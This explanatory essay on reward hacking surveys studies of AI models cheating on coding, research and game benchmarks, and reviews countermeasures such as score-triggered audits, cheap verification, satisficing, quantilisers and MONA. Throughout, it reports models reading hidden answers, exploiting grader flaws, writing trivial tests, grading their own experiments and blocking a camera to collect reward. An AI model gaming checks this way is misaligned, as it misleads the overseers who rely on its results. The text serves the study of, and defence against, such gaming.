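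The scores differ too. HCAST scores stop at 1, and many of its tasks are pass or fail, while RE-Bench leaves room for unusually high scores. A model that has solved an HCAST task honestly therefore has nothing to gain by cheating, but on RE-Bench it can always try for more. This would fit the argument about higher targets, although METR doesn't make that argument. METR also searched for cheating more thoroughly on RE-Bench, which may explain some of the gap. It checked every run of the RE-Bench tasks where it had found cheating among the high scores, but used another model to pick out suspicious HCAST runs.

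*ImpossibleBench* measures the effect of test visibility more directly. When the researchers hid the tests, the share of impossible tasks that models passed fell almost to zero. This drop is partly inevitable, because a model can hardly guess that a hidden test expects a wrong answer. The result shows that models need to see the tests to cheat successfully, but it doesn't show that they would stop trying to cheat if the tests were hidden.

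Cheating can even be more common when scoring is hidden. Thaman's tasks were chains of up to seven steps. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and then jumped at five. If every step carried the same small risk, the rate would rise smoothly. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked on data the model couldn't see, so the model could no longer test its own work. Thaman thinks this uncertainty made the model more likely to take shortcuts.

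The two findings can both be true. A visible scoring function makes gaming easier because the model can find the exploit more readily. When the check is hidden, the model has more trouble knowing when honest work is good enough, so reaching the target honestly becomes harder.

### Whether more capable models cheat less

If cheating depends on how hard a task is for a particular model, better models should cheat less on the same tasks. Gabor and colleagues found this among Anthropic's reasoning models, whose cheating rates fell as they solved more of the problems, but found no clear trend over time across all developers. They caution that the improvement may be partly an illusion, because newer models might cheat on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

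Suppose two models each cheat whenever their chance of solving a problem honestly is below 20%. The older model reaches this point at difficulty 5 and the newer one at difficulty 8. If the hardest problem in a benchmark has difficulty 7, the older model will cheat on some problems and the newer one on none. The newer model looks more honest, although both follow the same rule. In Thaman's results, the two Claude models cheated only on the hard versions, which fits this pattern, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

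Impossible tasks avoid this problem, because no model can solve them honestly. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their SWE-bench tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so their improvement can't come only from finding the tasks easier. In Roth and colleagues' games, skill and cheating had no clear relation. Among 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without cheating and Gemma 4 the fewest, yet both cheated in about 9% of sessions. GLM 5.1 was nearly as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but cheated in 26% of sessions.

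More recent coding models still cheat on difficult problems. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 repair tasks from large software projects, such as the Linux operating system, and removed every copy of the real repairs. Eight were recent Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, and nearly all of these searched for the missing answers, usually after honest work had stalled. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a comment or to add a label for a file type. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, never cheated by Gui's definition.

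Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the searches, but the study measures difficulty in an odd way. It uses how much a task's reward varied between attempts. On a task that a model either passes or fails, with a chance p of passing, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)).

The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is 0.3 both when a model passes 90% of the time and when it passes 10% of the time, and it is highest when the model passes half the time, so it can't distinguish an easy task from a nearly impossible one. The comparison also has only three runs per model on each task and no statistical test. Still, the two tasks without searches were plainly easy.

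A model's clean record on one test is weak evidence that related models won't cheat on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate in BaitBench, at 76.1% of runs, although a later model from the same family was the cleanest in Gui's results. The rate across all seven agents was 57.1%, and explicitly warning them against shortcuts lowered it by only about 6 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it did record experiments.

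The same model can cheat at very different rates depending on the exploit. In the games of Roth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8% of sessions and used a planted bug in 36%. In BaitBench, it cheated in 69.4% of runs. A model may treat opening an answer file as clearly forbidden, a bug as part of the game, and a quirk in the data as something a good analyst would use. Hack rates on an easy test and a hard one are therefore comparable only if both tests offer the same exploit.

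## Scrutiny that rises with the score, and limits on the score sought

Checks that tighten as scores rise make gaming harder at just the scores where honest work is hardest. The fourth premise of the argument is that they don't tighten fast enough. Suppose that scrutiny adds k·s² to the cost of gaming in the original cost example, where k measures how fast the checks tighten:

H(s) = s² and G(s) = 30 + s + k·s².

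The two costs are equal when (1 − k)s² − s − 30 = 0.

| k | Crossover score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 23 |
| 1 or more | none |

If checks tighten half as fast as honest work gets harder (k = 0.5), the crossover moves only from 6 to 8.8. Most of the protection comes as k approaches 1. If scrutiny instead adds a fixed amount for each point, a crossover always remains, because s² eventually outgrows any straight line. For example, adding 10 per point moves the crossover to about 13.

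A fixed fine works like an exploit that is harder to find, and only delays the crossover. A fine of 200 that every cheat is certain to pay moves it to about 16. Cancelling the scores of detected cheats can work better. Suppose an auditor catches a share d of gamed attempts, and the system has to start again from nothing each time. A success then costs (30 + s)/(1 − d) on average, so honest work stays cheaper as long as

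d > 1 − (30 + s)/s².

The auditor has to catch 60% of cheats at a score of 10, 87.5% at 20 and 98.7% at 100. An auditor who catches 60% at every score protects only scores below 10.

### Why improbable scores invite audits

Detection may rise with the score even if no one plans it, because a score that honest work rarely reaches is suspicious. In the earlier mixture of honest and gamed candidates, 7% of those scoring above 2 were gamed, compared with 88% of those scoring above 4. An auditor with time for a fixed number of checks would therefore expect to find far more gamed candidates among those scoring above 4.

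Sometimes a score alone proves that something is wrong. The KernelBench benchmark asks AI systems to write kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip, and gives faster kernels higher scores. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how to rule out impossible speeds. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second. The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any faster time must come from a mistake or a cheat.

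Spectacular claims also attract scrutiny from outsiders. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of them found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. The company acknowledged the problem after outside tests failed to confirm its speed-ups. In a more systematic test, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest-scoring direct exploits were often easy to detect.

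Audits aimed only at the top scores miss some cheats, though. A speed limit doesn't catch a cheat whose reported speed is possible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends inspecting every high-scoring kernel by hand, even after all the automatic checks, because models find new exploits when developers block the old ones, and the new ones are often harder to detect.

Chicago's schools retested roughly a hundred classes a year, and in the years before 2002 they concentrated on those with the largest score gains. But Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, also suspected cheating in some classes with very strange answers but ordinary gains, where a bad teacher might have cheated to hide how little the pupils had learned. An audit of the largest gains would have missed these classes.

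The schools could retest at most 120 classes in 2002, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 cheated each year. A random sample of 120 would have included only about four to six cheating classes. The targeted retests led to investigations of 29 classes, so choosing whom to audit made a big difference. However, scrutiny deters gaming only if those caught face consequences, and until then teachers rarely had. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade that had led to punishment.

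Developers can also build suspicion into automatic selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adjusts best-of-n sampling by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score:

adjusted score = r − λ·α,

where r is the reward model's score, α measures how untypical the answer is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a typical answer with a score of 5 and an α of 0.5 beats an untypical one with a score of 8 and an α of 4. This works if the reward model makes its large mistakes on untypical answers. It does nothing about an exploit that the model already uses often, and it can reject a brilliant answer for being unusual.

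### When checking is easier than producing

Scrutiny can keep up with rising scores most easily when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, even as the task gets harder. Formal proofs have this property. A proof checker goes through the proof line by line, so its work depends on the length of the proof, not how long it took to find.

Checking a matrix product also takes much less work than computing it. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, one can choose a random list v of zeros and ones and compare C·v with A·(B·v). If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the comparison takes about 100 million operations, while multiplying A and B the standard way takes about 137 billion. Twenty comparisons, each with a new v, leave a wrong answer less than a one in a million chance of passing (ignoring rounding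 errors) and take only about a seventieth of the work of the multiplication. The advantage grows with the size of the matrices.

Rerunning a program on hidden data is less conclusive, but it works for many more tasks. The company could run its date converter on 400 dates the system was never given. A program with forty stored answers would fail almost at once, and one that is wrong on 1% of dates would fail at least one test 98% of the time. But a program that is wrong on one date in 10,000 would be caught only 4% of the time, and catching it 98% of the time would take about 40,000 test dates. Checking therefore requires more tests as the standard rises, although a computer can run 40,000 quickly.

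Tests also catch only the faults they are designed to detect. On GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software faster, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found that about 30% of the models' solutions were hacks. Correctness tests rejected many of these, but hacks that passed still made up 18% of all attempts.

A long report is much harder to check. Suppose it makes 300 claims and one important claim is false. A reader who checks ten at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. The report may also score higher for being longer, and the added length gives the reader more work.

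When a system uses persuasion, it tries to influence the check itself. If the score is a reader's verdict, a second reader with the same weaknesses is likely to make the same mistake. More effort doesn't always help, as the programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

Research claims can have both problems, since a system that designs, runs and reports an experiment also produces the evidence people use to judge it. Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models 38 tasks without asking them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks but only 2.9% of attempts at narrower programming tasks. On one research task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from weaker checks.

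Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measure outside the system's control and recomputing results independently. Recomputing is practical when the result comes from a program that runs in an hour. If the result comes from a two-year medical trial, an independent repeat takes another two years, so checking the result is no easier than producing it.

### Settling for less than the highest score

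When checks can't keep up with rising scores, people can set a lower target. Satisficing means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In the original cost example, a target of 5 costs 25 by honest work and 35 by gaming, so a process that stops there gains nothing by gaming. Similarly, a short search through possible worlds is safer because it will probably end before it finds a siren world.

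Limiting the score sought gives up the honest work above the target. A process with a budget of 100 could have reached 10 honestly, but it stops at 5. In the mixture of honest and gamed candidates, accepting the first one that scores above 2 gives an average true value of 2.2. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates by true value would give about 3.85, so stopping early loses about 1.65. But choosing the highest score among those 10,000 usually gives a gamed candidate, and stopping early loses nothing compared with that.

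Satisficing needs a target below the crossover, which varies from task to task. If a harder task doubles the effort of honest work to 2s², the crossover falls from 6 to about 4.1, and a target of 5 is no longer safe. The system must also accept an ordinary chance of success. If honest work reaches the target 95% of the time and tampering reaches it 99% of the time, a system that maximises its probability of success will tamper, even though it no longer maximises the score.

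A bounded reward limits what a system can gain but does not set a score at which it must stop. Suppose the system earns 12 for each point and has the costs from the original example. Without a limit, gaming nets 11s − 30 at a score of s, which grows for as long as the score can rise, while honest work nets at most 36, at a score of 6. If the reward stops growing at 5 points, honest work nets 60 − 25 = 35 and gaming nets 60 − 35 = 25. If it stops growing at 7 points, gaming nets 47, which is more than the 36 from honest work.

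Setting a limit therefore requires knowing where the crossover is, just as setting a satisficing target does. A limit also removes any reason to do excellent work instead of good work, as the profit cap did for the trading system. A low maximum isn't enough by itself, as the date converter's forty tests showed.

### Stopping training early

A developer who can't say which scores are safe may still be able to tell when training is becoming risky. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by a list of numbers, η, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation, then adding the results, gives the policy's total reward. A reward function is therefore a direction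 in the space of possible policies, and the angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true objective measures how far apart they are.

Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also increases true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the edge of the space, where some action can't become any more or less frequent, and has to slide along the edge. The score still rises, but more slowly for each unit of change in behaviour, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective. The rule is to stop when

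(gain in proxy reward) / (change in η) < sin θ × (the proxy's steepest possible rate of gain).

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the score rises at less than half its steepest rate. If θ is 10 degrees, training stops at about 17% of that rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards in random places. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It has to stop optimisation as soon as the score on any possible true objective within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most would still be rising.

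If the developer underestimates the angle θ, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the training data or from expensive expert judgements. This would be difficult for a large language model, because the estimate has to cover behaviour that the experts may never have seen.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantilisers limit how strongly a system selects for the score, without assuming that the evaluator is nearly right. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 1%,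 in proportion to how common each action is in the trusted distribution.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution D. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a),

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution. Suppose human traders would cause a crash once in a million actions, and a crash does 10,000 units of harm. Their expected harm is 0.01 per action. A quantiliser with q = 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 actions, for an expected harm of at most 1. If causing a crash has the highest score, a maximiser does it every time, for a harm of 10,000.

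*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a similar guarantee holds for true value. If the proxy never underrates an action and overrates the trusted actions by k on average, the quantiliser's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. The table assumes that k is 0.01 and that the trusted actions' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

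| q | Average score | Greatest increase in expected harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 times | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 33 times | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times | −6.63 |

Narrowing the top fraction from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.7 to the average score but allows ten times as much harm. This limit gives up any honest performance better than a typical action in the top fraction, including any good idea the trusted people would never have had.

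The guarantee is useful only if harm is much rarer than q in the trusted distribution. In the mixture where 1% of candidates were gamed, a quantiliser with q = 1% could pick a gamed candidate every time, though with the tails in that example it would do so about 12% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling has the same upper limit, because an output can win only if it is among the hundred draws, so it is at most a hundred times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. Best-of-n goes wrong when exploits are common enough that this limit doesn't keep them rare among the chosen outputs.

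*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. Carey's experiments show that there are problems even with copying human behaviour, the obvious source. He used three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, including a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the reward in all three, and the quantilisers achieved more true reward. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one task, a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

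Favouring high scores without always choosing the highest has worked in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot-control models completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection. Using this method to choose among 75 candidate actions added about 8 or 9 percentage points. Making the choice much more random removed most of this gain.

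Quantilisers also have trouble with harm that takes several decisions. If a system makes two decisions and quantilises each at 1%, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. To keep the limit at 100, the system has to quantilise whole plans, which requires ranking long plans by score and having a trusted distribution over them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that limits on the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they weaken a system's planning everywhere, including where it would have been harmless. The paper favours limiting how far ahead a system is rewarded for planning during training.

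### MONA and plans with several steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so it can teach a system to prepare an exploit now and collect the reward later. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

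In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that has to count the items in a list. It can write a single test with an empty list, whose correct answer is 0, and then a program that always returns 0.

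Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer gives easy tests 0.8 and thorough tests 0.9. The program then scores 1 on easy tests and p on thorough ones, where p depends on how hard the problem is. Ordinary training compares 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 with 0.9 + p, so it favours easy tests whenever p is below 0.9. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.9, so it favours thorough tests however hard the problem is, and harder honest work no longer strengthens the incentive for this kind of gaming.

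The results fit this. With ordinary training, the model earned a high reward by writing easy tests, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers kept back. With MONA, it earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on those tests. The exploit appeared in both versions during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In a simpler experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Agents trained to plan one step ahead did not learn to block the camera, while those trained with a long enough horizon did. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but Farquhar and colleagues could still find one that avoided the exploit.

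MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. A model can still write good tests and then a program that stores their answers, as the date converter did. Farquhar and colleagues reduced this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that people can detect such cheating more easily when it happens within one step, provided each step is small enough to evaluate.

MONA loses honest performance when the overseer can't recognise a good plan. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

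MONA also depends on the overseer rating preparation for an exploit below honest work. Filan objects that if easy tests and thorough tests earned the same approval, nothing in the method would favour the thorough ones. Lindner agrees that the model's choice would then depend on its initial habits. He thinks the rater in the experiment slightly preferred thorough tests, as a person probably would, but the researchers did not test a reward for correctness alone.

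The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model finish the task. The trained model learned to prepare exploits for the fixed copy to carry out, so the gaming returned even though this method seems more accurate than an estimate.
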